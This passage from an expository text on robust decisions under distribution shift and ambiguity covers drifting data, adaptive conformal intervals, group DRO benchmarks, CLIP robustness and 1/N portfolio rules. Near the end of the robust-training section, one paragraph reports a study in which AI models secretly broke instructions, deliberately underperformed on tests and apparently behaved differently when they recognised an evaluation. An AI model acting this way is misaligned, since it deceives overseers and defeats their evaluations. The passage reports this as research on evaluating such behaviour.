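In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025) build ambiguity sets for this situation by centring a Wasserstein ball on a weighted sample in which older observations count for less. They choose the weights to balance sampling error against drift. Across many settings, weights that fall linearly to zero did better than a fixed window or exponential smoothing. In the example above, such weights would span about 144 observations and reduce the error from 0.150 to 0.144. Their guarantees assume a known limit on the drift, but they suggest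 choosing this limit in practice by how well the resulting decisions perform.

The same trade-off appears in online learning, where dynamic regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss from making the best decision at every step. Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi showed in 2015 that for convex losses with noisy feedback, the lowest achievable dynamic regret over T steps grows like V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the loss functions. If the loss functions change by v at each step, V is vT and the average regret per step stays proportional to v^(1/3). Besbes and colleagues' method restarts the learner about every (T/V)^(2/3) steps, which is every 100 steps for v = 0.001. Keehan and colleagues find that their exponents match these over a wide range of drift values.

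### Intervals that adapt

Conformal prediction turns any forecast into an interval. To cover 90 per cent of outcomes, it makes the interval wide enough to have covered about 90 per cent of the outcomes in a held-out sample. This coverage is guaranteed if the new outcome is exchangeable with the held-out ones, but not in general under shift. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, conformal intervals covered at least 94.6 per cent of outcomes on random splits but 48 to 75 per cent on average under severe shift.

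Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the intervals as outcomes arrive. A simple version changes the half-width q after each outcome:

new q = old q + η × (miss − 0.1),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1, each miss widens q by 0.09 and each success narrows it by 0.01. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

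miss rate − 0.1 = (final q − initial q) / (ηT).

If q ends within 2 of where it started, the miss rate over 10,000 outcomes is between 9.8 and 10.2 per cent, whatever changes occurred along the way. The learner doesn't have to model the drift or assume a limit on its speed.

This guarantee covers only the long-run average. Suppose q is 1 and a sudden change puts every outcome at a distance of 3 from its forecast. The interval misses 23 times in a row before it is wide enough. A larger η would speed up the recovery but make the width less stable in quiet periods. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) compares several adaptive methods on simulated data with gradual and sudden changes. Averaging several versions of one method gave better coverage in the worst stretches than a standard method, but slightly wider intervals, even when nothing changed. Someone who can't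 tolerate 23 misses in a row would need wide intervals before the change, when recent data would not justify them.

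## Do robust training methods help when real data change?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Developers who expect conditions to change can instead use robust training, which minimises the worst-case loss over an ambiguity set, in the hope that the set covers the conditions in deployment. Most experiments comparing the two predate 2025 and used classifiers much smaller than today's leading systems. In these experiments, robust training did well when the developers knew which groups of examples might become more common, but seldom otherwise.

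### Training for the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks on data with a misleading pattern. To make their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, usually putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network can do well on average by relying on the background, but it will fail if waterbirds on land become common.

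Their method, group DRO, divides the training examples into groups, which here are the four combinations of bird and background. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the problem becomes

min over θ of max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and P_g is the distribution of examples in group g. The developer has to know the group of every training example, but the network doesn't need this information in deployment.

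Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the network had to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually appear with contradictions. The table gives percentage accuracy on test examples.

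| Dataset and training | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
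| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO made little difference on two of the three datasets. The networks are large enough to classify almost every training example correctly, so the loss is close to zero in every group, and minimising the worst group's loss is almost the same as minimising the average. The networks failed on new examples from the rare groups, which the training loss does not measure. A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping the training early, prevents a perfect fit. The network then makes some training errors, and group DRO distributes them across the groups differently than minimising the average loss does. On CelebA with a strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy was 2.3 points lower on average but 49 points higher in the worst group.

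More data should narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, which is one part of the problem. In the Waterbirds network that combined group DRO with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues model such gaps as shrinking with the square root of the group's size. By that model, a hundred times as much data would cut the gap in the smallest group to about 1.5 points. But the ordinary network with the same penalty classified only 35.7 per cent of its worst group correctly even in training. Waterbirds on land carry 1.2 per cent of the weight in the average loss however many images there are, so when a network cannot fit every image, misclassifying these birds still adds little to the loss it is trained to minimise.

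### Why a ball can give back the ordinary classifier

Developers often don't know which groups matter. A divergence ball doesn't require them to choose groups, because it includes every reweighting of the training data up to a certain size. But Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that using one often achieves very little in classification.

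The reason is easiest to see when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. An opponent who reweights the data can only move weight from correct answers to mistakes, and since all mistakes cost the same, it makes no difference which ones receive it. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate e. For a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, it is

e + √(0.1 · e(1 − e)),

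as long as this stays below 1. A classifier with an error rate of 5 per cent has a worst case of 11.9 per cent, and one with an error rate of 10 per cent has a worst case of 19.5 per cent. A larger radius raises both figures but keeps their order, so the robust choice is always the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training distribution. If the worst-case error reaches 1, the ball can no longer distinguish between classifiers at all.

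Suppose one bird classifier misclassifies 4 per cent of images overall but 60 per cent of waterbirds on land, while another misclassifies 5 per cent overall and no more than 15 per cent of any group. Robust training over the ball would select the first classifier, while group DRO would select the second because its worst-group error is lower.

In practice, developers train with smooth losses that stand in for the error rate, but Hu and colleagues show that this doesn't avoid the problem. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, robust training with the usual losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. They also show, for two-class problems and predictions of a single number, that with finite data and a restricted class of models, a solution of the robust problem is also a solution of ordinary training with a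 steeper loss, in the sense that small adjustments to the model improve neither objective. A steeper loss gives more influence to outliers, including mislabelled examples, so the classifier may become more fragile without becoming more robust to shift.

These results do not undermine the earlier examples of the baker and the power company, because those decisions involve quantities and training uses the same loss that matters in practice. Hu and colleagues accept that a divergence ball can give real protection in such problems, although outliers remain a danger.

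Their remedy for classification is to shrink the ambiguity set by building in assumptions about the structure of the shift. Darzi and Marx (2025) later do this in *Structured Robustness for Distribution Shifts* by limiting the opponent to specified kinds of transformation. They report that their method outperforms the methods they compared it with on synthetic data and images, and they calculate how many additional samples a more flexible opponent requires. Without any specified transformations, their method reduces to standard DRO.

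### Places the model has never seen

Knowing the groups helps only if the deployment data are a mixture of them. In domain generalisation, a developer has data from several sources, called domains, and the model has to work in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven collections of images. One collection contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the model trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. Every method got the same network architectures and the same number of tuning attempts, and the study trained 45,900 networks in total.

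Ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy in the unseen domains, group DRO 65.5 and the best method 67.2. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three tuning procedures. The ordinarily trained networks also beat the best previously published results on four collections, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images. They leave open that the alternatives could help, but each alternative assumes that some feature of the data stays the same across domains, which nobody can test before seeing the new domain.

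One of their findings complicates the advice to tune a model by holding out whole environments. Ordinary training averaged 63.8 per cent accuracy when they chose its settings that way, and 67.0 when they used random examples from the training domains. Most of the difference came from one artificial dataset, in which the relation between an image and its label changes from domain to domain. With so few domains, results on the one held out can be a poor predictor of results on the next. Choosing the settings on data from the test domain raised ordinary training to 68.9 per cent and group DRO to 68.4, which was a larger gain for group DRO.

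*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets in which the change between training and test data resembles one that developers face in practice. The table shows the accuracy of models on five of them, in per cent. The second column shows accuracy without the shift, a comparison the researchers had to construct differently for different datasets.

| Task and measure | Without the shift | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
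|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Land use in satellite images, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Code completion, new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Star ratings from reviews, new users, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Group DRO improved only one of the ten results, the one for toxic comments. That is also the only dataset in which the change consists entirely of different proportions of groups already in the training data, so the ambiguity set contained the test distribution. The tumour slides used for testing come from a new hospital, whose staff stain and photograph slides differently, so no mixture of data from the old hospitals matches the new data. The difference between the two methods on these slides was well within the variation between training runs.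 On photographs from new camera traps, group DRO lowered the score for recognising animals from 31.0 to 23.9.

Koh and colleagues selected datasets where a change of setting harmed performance, so these drops do not show how often such changes cause harm. They left out others they examined, including one on object recognition for self-driving cars in different places, because performance hardly fell.

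### When the relation itself changes

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared as *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examines 172 pairs of training and target distributions from eight datasets of tabular records, such as census returns. In the expanded version of August 2025, which covers 45 methods in 90,000 configurations, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Model type and tuning affected performance more than the choice of ambiguity set or its radius.

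The most common shift in these data was concept shift, where people with the same recorded characteristics have different outcomes in the two places. Most research on robust learning has focused on covariate shift instead. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examined 7,650 pairs and also found that concept shift is more common in tables. It suggests that a table often lacks variables that matter, whereas a photograph usually contains everything needed to recognise what it shows.

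A missing variable can create a concept shift even when the underlying relation is stable. Suppose that everywhere, 70 per cent of managers who speak good English earn over $50,000, and 30 per cent of other managers do. If 90 per cent of managers speak good English in one region and 20 per cent do in another, then 66 per cent earn over $50,000 in the first and 38 per cent in the second. A model trained on the first region without information about language will be wrong in the second, and more records from the first cannot correct it. Once the data include language, the only remaining shift is in the proportion of managers who speak good English.

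Wang and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on Californian incomes and tested them in Puerto Rico. The largest concept shifts were among educated people in fields such as business and teaching, where communication matters. When they added each person's English ability from the census records, performance in Puerto Rico improved significantly for all 22 algorithms in that experiment. The same variable gave no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota, so deciding what to collect required understanding the particular shift.

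The researchers also compared two ways of gathering 250 new examples from Puerto Rico. Sampling from the part of the population with the largest concept shift helped more than sampling at random. DRO performed markedly better when they used Puerto Rican data only to choose between configurations. Much of the weakness of robust training in these tests therefore seems to come from choosing the uncertainty set without information about the target.

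Companies may learn about such a shift only after it has happened. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an American online retailer that used a model to identify customers who were likely to leave. Outcomes that became known a few months later showed that the model had done much worse on customers who joined after a marketing campaign. Group DRO could not have included these customers as a group, because the company had no outcomes for them yet.

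### More data or more varied data

If robust objectives often fail, perhaps large datasets make them unnecessary. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data for more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. In many cases, the two accuracies were almost perfectly related. In one test, 219 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, classified new photographs that other researchers had gathered in the same way. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained 99.6 per cent of the variation.

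More data of the same kind moved models along the line but not above it. Miller and colleagues trained networks on between 1 and 80 per cent of another image collection, and all of them stayed on the same line as networks trained on the full set. Ordinary training on a larger sample therefore improved accuracy on the shifted images too, but the models were still less accurate on those images than on familiar ones.

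Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy after a shift. On the tumour slides from WILDS, models that were 95 per cent accurate at the old hospitals were anywhere from about 50 per cent (no better than guessing) to 95 per cent accurate at the new one. Test results from the old hospitals were therefore almost no help in choosing a model, much like the equal test scores that D'Amour and colleagues studied. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse after the shift. In the tables that Wang and colleagues studied, the relation became less consistent as concept shift grew stronger.

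Some models do rise above the line. The best-known early example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web with their captions. Typical ImageNet models lose about 12 points on the new photographs, while CLIP models lose about 6. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use a measure called effective robustness:

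accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts from familiar data.

For a model that scores 75 per cent on ImageNet, the line predicts a score of 63 per cent on the new photographs. If the model scores 69 per cent on them, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues tested several explanations for CLIP's advantage. Earlier experiments had ruled out dataset size alone, since training on random subsets of the same data changed accuracy but not effective robustness. To test whether captions explained the advantage, the researchers recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, then trained one model with these captions and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The model trained with captions had roughly the same effective robustness as ordinary ImageNet models. The researchers also used a simple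 text search to replace the captions of a more varied collection with class labels. Training on those labels, without any language model, matched the performance of CLIP-style training.

They conclude that the variety of the images accounts for nearly all of the robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use varied images without labelling each one. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) is more cautious. It notes that these experiments used low-accuracy models and that the cause of CLIP's robustness remains an open question.

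More data from the same source reduces only sampling error, but data from new sources can reduce the shift itself by bringing the training distribution closer to the one in deployment. On the satellite images in WILDS, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent when Koh and colleagues included images from later years in training, even though the training set was about the same size.

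Variety in training helps only if it covers what will change. Miller and colleagues found that first training a network on ImageNet changed the relation for camera-trap photographs but not for satellite images. For the tumour slides, training on ImageNet first did not make performance at the new hospital more predictable. Strong random changes to the training images narrowed the range of results there but did not eliminate it. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a narrower task, can also undo some of the benefit. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and co-authors in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning.

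### Adapting after deployment

A developer who cannot foresee the shift may be able to adapt the model when it occurs, an approach Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered promising. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using data from the place where it is used. If only new inputs are available, as when the clinic has temperatures but no flu tests, the correction depends on an assumption about the kind of shift. The 2024 study of 7,650 pairs uses a large pretrained language model to turn each row of a table into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and trains a smaller network on the result. According to the paper's title, these embeddings improve adaptation to concept shifts. The language model may supply general knowledge that the table lacks, but that knowledge can't cover every local relation.

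Language models face a similar problem when developers train them on human judgements of which of two answers is better, because the people who made them may differ from the eventual users. Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues adapted group DRO to this setting in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). They trained on opinions from several countries and improved results for the worst-served groups. Zaiyan Xu and colleagues used Wasserstein and KL balls instead in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), and reported gains when test preferences differed from training preferences. Hu's result about error rates doesn't directly apply, because a language model's answers can be better or worse, not just right or wrong. But group DRO still offers no guarantee to users whose preferences are unlike any mixture of the known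 groups.

A test can also differ from deployment because the model can tell that it is a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being evaluated. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. More evaluations that the models recognise would make the 0.4 per cent figure more precise, but would not show how often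 the models act covertly when they believe they are not being tested.

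## Does diversification protect against ambiguity, and does learning replace it?

Someone who can't tell which forecast will fail after a change can rely on several, just as an investor can hold shares in several companies. Diversifying reduces risk as long as the options don't all fail together. Whether it also reduces ambiguity depends on how the forecasts' errors are related.

### Averaging risk and averaging ambiguity

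Suppose the yearly return on each of N assets has a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and the returns are independent. An investor who puts 1/N of her money into each asset gets a return with variance N × (1/N)² × 0.2² = 0.04/N. The standard deviation is therefore 20 per cent divided by √N, which is 2 per cent for 100 assets. If every pair of assets had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation would never fall below about 11 per cent, however many she held, because the assets would share some of their risk.

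Now suppose that she also doesn't know the expected returns. Her estimate for each asset could be wrong by up to λ = 2 percentage points, whatever the errors in the others. Let w_i be the share of her money in asset i. She invests everything and holds no negative positions, so the shares are at least zero and add up to one. In the worst case, every estimate is too high by λ, and her expected return falls short by

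Σ w_i λ = λ.

The shortfall is 2 points with one asset and still 2 points with 100.

Diversification does help if the errors share a limited budget. Let e_i be the amount by which the estimate for asset i is too high, and suppose that √(Σ e_i²) can be at most λ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

largest shortfall = max over e of Σ w_i e_i = λ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ = √(Σ w_i²).

With equal weights, ‖w‖₂ is 1/√N, so 100 assets reduce the largest shortfall to a tenth.

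| | 1 asset | 100 assets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of return, independent risks | 20% | 2% |
| Largest shortfall, separate limits of 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Largest shortfall, shared budget of 2 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |

The improvement in the last row comes from assuming a shared budget of 2 points. With 100 assets, that budget means that if all the estimates are equally wrong, each is wrong by at most 0.2 points. But buying 99 more assets doesn't improve the estimate for the first one. If each estimate is typically wrong by 2 points, √(Σ e_i²) is about 20 points, and a budget of that size raises the largest shortfall back to 2 points.

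That figure is very pessimistic if the errors are independent sampling errors, since the average of 100 such errors is typically only about 0.2 points. The larger budget protects against the mistake of buying the assets with the highest estimates, many of which will be too high by chance. But if all the estimates rely on the same overoptimistic forecast of economic growth, they share an error that adding more assets won't average out.

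Diversification can also remove ambiguity completely when the worst case for one asset is the best case for another. If an oil producer has an expected return of 5 + e per cent and an airline has one of 5 − e, a portfolio split equally between them has an expected return of exactly 5 per cent, whatever e is. For the same reason, the maxmin chooser with the three-coloured urn valued her tickets for b and c at $20 each but $50 together.

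### A law of large numbers for ambiguity

Under the ordinary law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from one distribution converges to the expected value. In 2005, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proved a version for a class of ambiguous beliefs. The average ends up between the lowest and highest expected values that the beliefs allow, but it need not converge.

Epstein and Schneider had applied the same idea in 2003 to variables they called "independently and indistinguishably distributed". The learner has the same information about each variable, but the variables' distributions may differ.

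Suppose the coin ball in the changing urn is known to be black, so each draw has a chance of black somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Someone holds 10,000 tickets, each paying one cent if a different draw is black. The standard deviation of the total payout is at most 50 cents, so almost no risk remains, but the expected payout could still be anywhere from $40 to $80. A maxmin chooser values all the tickets together at $40, the same as a single ticket that pays $100 if one draw is black.

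The share of black draws also may never converge, because the administrators could alternate between one and three black balls in longer and longer runs.

### Equal weights under extreme ambiguity

Splitting money equally between the available options is known as the 1/N rule. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, showed that it can be the limit of robust decisions as ambiguity grows. Their investor must invest all her money and minimises her worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of radius κ around an estimated distribution. For the risk measures they study, the worst case is

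estimated risk + Cκ‖w‖_q,

where C depends on the risk measure and q on how the distance is defined. If risk means expected loss plus γ standard deviations, and the distance is based on squared movements, then q is 2 and C is √(1 + γ²). The second term is then the same two-norm as before. Equal weights make it as small as possible, and it dominates the first term as κ grows.

The effect appears even when the investor ignores risk and cares only about expected return. Suppose she estimates returns of 6 per cent for asset A and 4 per cent for asset B, and shorts neither. To choose robustly, she maximises w_A × 6 + w_B × 4 − κ‖w‖₂.

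| Radius κ, in points | Share in A | Share in B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 57% | 43% |
| 20 | 54% | 46% |

All the diversification in this table comes from ambiguity. The shares approach one half but never reach it.

The theorem requires a convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and has the same C for every portfolio. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, meets the last condition, but expected utility generally does not. With a distance based on absolute movements, q is infinite, the norm is the largest weight, and equal weights become exactly optimal at a finite radius.

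Pflug and colleagues tested this on seven market indices, using 151 weekly returns from 2007 to 2010. Equal weights minimised the worst-case conditional value-at-risk once the ambiguity radius reached 0.026, about a third of the general bound they had proved. Spread evenly over the indices, that radius moves each weekly return by less than 0.4 percentage points. If weekly returns have a standard deviation of 3 per cent, their average over 151 weeks has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so the ambiguity needed for equal weights is not absurdly large.

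In this model, learning gradually replaces the 1/N rule. More data justify a smaller ball, and the portfolio moves back towards the one that looks best on the estimates. But with seven assets, halving the guaranteed radius takes 128 times as much data, or about 370 years of weekly returns here. Pflug and colleagues take the 1/N rule's good record as a sign that the models it beats are not accurate enough, and they don't recommend equal weights in general.

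The rule also depends on how the options are listed. With one stock fund and one bond fund, it puts half the money in stocks. If the stock fund is then split into two identical funds, the rule puts two thirds in stocks. Pflug and colleagues' model would do the same at a large radius, because its ambiguity set includes distributions in which the identical funds have different returns. Pflug and colleagues cite experiments by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler in which people who saw more stock funds on the menu invested more in stocks. A later study of actual pension plans found no statistical evidence of this effect, although about two thirds of the investors followed the 1/N rule.

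### When ambiguity leads to fewer assets

The investor in the last theorem has to invest everything. In *Strategies with Minimal Norm Are Optimal for Expected Utility Maximization Under High Model Ambiguity*, Carassus and Wiesel (2024) let her maximise expected utility over any closed set of portfolios. As the Wasserstein radius grows, her choice converges to a portfolio with the smallest norm in that set. In the limit, she holds no risky assets if she is allowed to avoid them, but if she must put at least half her money into them, she puts in exactly half, divided equally.

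They also show that if large losses can have unlimited disutility, the worst-case expected utility of every risky portfolio falls without limit as the radius grows. This includes the equally weighted portfolio, even though it is the best one she is allowed.

Sass and Westphal (2021), in *Robust Utility Maximizing Strategies under Model Uncertainty and their Convergence*, found the same pattern with continuous trading. An investor holds no stocks if her ambiguity set includes the possibility that they all earn only the safe interest rate. If she has to hold some, high ambiguity leads to equal weights when her ambiguity set is a ball, but to other weights when she knows more about some stocks than others. Suppose error in the first asset's estimate counts twice as much against the shared budget as error in the second's. The largest shortfall is then proportional to √(w₁² + 4w₂²), which is smallest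 with 80 per cent in the first asset and 20 per cent in the second.

Separate limits can have a similar effect. Suppose a domestic and a foreign stock have independent returns, with the same standard deviation of 20 per cent and estimated premium of 5 points over the safe rate. The domestic premium could be 1 point lower and the foreign one 4 points lower, so the worst-case premiums are 4 points and 1 point. An investor who weighs worst-case expected return against variance holds the stocks in a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of equally. Because of ambiguity, she accepts a riskier mix of stocks, with a standard deviation of 16.5 per cent instead of 14.1.

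Raman Uppal and Tan Wang studied this kind of unequal ambiguity in 2003. Pham, Wei and Zhou (2018) explain in *Portfolio diversification and model uncertainty* that it could partly account for investors' tendency to hold too many domestic stocks. In that case, learning would increase diversification. If better data on the foreign stock reduced its possible shortfall from 4 points to 1, the investor in the example would go back to holding equal amounts. But Pham and colleagues also describe a model in which investors choose what to learn about. Under some assumptions, these investors study the assets they already know best and become less diversified.

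Pham and colleagues let both expected returns and correlations be ambiguous. They describe each asset by its Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. If the correlations are known and the ambiguity about expected returns reflects them, more ambiguity reduces all the risky holdings but leaves their proportions unchanged. Above a threshold level of ambiguity, the investor holds no risky assets.

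Ambiguity about correlations does change the proportions. Take two assets with Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.3. The benefit of adding the second to a holding of the first is proportional to 0.3 − 0.5ρ, where ρ is their correlation, so the second adds nothing at ρ = 0.6. If ρ could be anything from 0.2 to 0.7, a range that includes 0.6, the robust investor holds only the first asset. If ρ is certainly below 0.6, she buys both. With complete ambiguity about correlations, she holds only the asset with the highest Sharpe ratio, however many assets there are. Pham and colleagues report that Liu and Zeng found a milder effect in market data, where an investor facing ambiguous correlations held 17 of 100 stocks on average.

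### When returns have a floor

The limiting result of Pflug and colleagues depends on losses being unbounded, but stocks cannot lose more than their whole value. Hsieh and Gan (2026), in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization*, assume that each asset's return has a minimum and a maximum. Once the radius is large enough, the ball contains every distribution within these limits, and the best decision is to put everything into the asset with the highest minimum return. If one asset could lose at most 30 per cent and the others 40, the investor buys only the first. If all the minimum returns are equal, every portfolio without negative positions is equally good.

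A Wasserstein ball of moderate size sets a shared limit on how far the assets' returns can move, so spreading money over more assets reduces the damage from any given movement. When the ball is large enough for every return to fall to its minimum at once, each asset in effect has its own separate limit, and spreading money no longer helps.

Hsieh and Gan also simulated a portfolio of 475 stocks and a safe asset from 2021 to 2025. They chose new weights each month using the previous month's daily returns.

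| Portfolio | Total return | Yearly volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | 518% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Robust, radius 0.01 | 364% | 29% | 1.11 |
| Robust, radius 0.1 | 110% | 19% | 0.71 |
| Robust, radius 1 | 81% | 16% | 0.63 |
| Equal weights at the start | 83% | 16% | 0.63 |

With 476 assets, a radius of 1 is far below the threshold in the theorem, so it is unsurprising that this portfolio performed like equal weights. The comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better, partly because it included only stocks with complete records for the whole period, which nobody could have identified in advance. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years also has a standard error of about 0.45, larger than most of the differences in the table.

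### How much data justifies leaving equal weights?

In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the 1/N rule with 14 models of portfolio choice on seven datasets. Several of the models were designed to reduce estimation error. None consistently beat the 1/N rule on Sharpe ratio, turnover or certainty-equivalent return, the sure return an investor would find equally attractive. DeMiguel and his colleagues estimated, using parameters based on the US stock market, that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the 1/N rule with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

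A simplified calculation shows why the requirement grows with the number of assets. Suppose that an investor maximises expected return minus γ/2 times the variance, knows the variances and correlations, and estimates the N expected returns from T months of data. If S* is the highest monthly Sharpe ratio available, she would get S*²/(2γ) with perfect knowledge. Estimation error costs her N/(2γT) on average. Someone who divides her risky investment equally, and chooses the best total amount, gets S_e²/(2γ), where S_e is the Sharpe ratio of equal weights. The first investor therefore does better on average only if

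T > N / (S*² − S_e²).

With Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, this gives about 3,100 months for 25 assets and 6,200 for 50, close to the published figures. But if the best portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, 25 assets would need only about 330 months. The amount of data she needs therefore depends on how much she could gain, which she would also have to estimate.

The figure for 50 assets became the popular claim that investors should wait 500 years before using the standard method. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* quotes a version of this claim from Gigerenzer and warns that the academic research is more complicated. The estimate applies to one method, and other researchers have looked for methods that need less data.

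*Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) points out that strategies using only variances and correlations avoid the error in estimating expected returns. Expected returns are much harder to learn than volatility. With ten years of daily data, the estimate of a stable standard deviation is typically within 2 per cent of its true value. But if returns have a yearly standard deviation of 20 per cent, the estimate of the expected yearly return still has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, and recording prices more often would not reduce it.

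Another option is to use equal weights only in part. In *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) describes work by Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou showing that a mixture of the 1/N rule and a more sophisticated strategy can beat both. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the original comparison favoured the 1/N rule by design, because it tested portfolios with high estimation error and extreme turnover.

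Later tests of the 1/N rule have had mixed results. Bowei Li tested 13 strategies that earlier papers had reported to beat it. All 13 did so on a standard dataset of 25 portfolios, grouped by company size and the ratio of book value to market value. On 6,000 datasets of randomly chosen US stocks, the result was the opposite, which suggests that some of the earlier successes came from the choice of data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original study and found that the 1/N rule is still hard to beat.

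Using the 1/N rule doesn't show that an investor dislikes ambiguity. Noguer i Alonso proves that an ordinary Bayesian also splits her risky investment equally if relabelling the assets wouldn't change her beliefs. If she knows the volatilities and her beliefs are symmetric only after adjusting for them, she weights each asset in inverse proportion to its volatility. Data that distinguish the assets therefore move her away from equal weights too. But she would still diversify if she knew the exact distribution, because the returns would still be risky.

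### Averaging over models

A decision-maker can also diversify across models by acting on the average of their forecasts. If M models have errors with variance 1 and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/M. The table shows the standard deviation of that error.

| Correlation between errors | 1 model | 5 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
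| 0.5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Bayesian model averaging weights each model's forecast by its posterior probability. As data accumulate, one model usually gets nearly all the weight, so learning ends the diversification. This is harmless if that model is true, but it can make forecasts worse if all the models are false. The learner from an earlier section believes that an urn's share of white balls is either 1/3 or 2/3, when it is really 3/5. A fixed average with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give the correct forecast of 0.6. Bayes' rule instead moves all the weight to 2/3, because posterior weights reflect how likely each model is to be true, not how well the models forecast in combination. If she chose the weights by how well the average itself predicts the draws, a method called stacking, she would arrive at 0.2 and 0.8.

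### Bayesian averaging after a shift

Averaging can also fail when the posterior remains spread out. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and co-authors studied Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior. They approximated the posterior closely, using a method that requires a lot of computation. The averages did well on images like the training images, but on corrupted images they could do much worse than a single network trained in the usual way.

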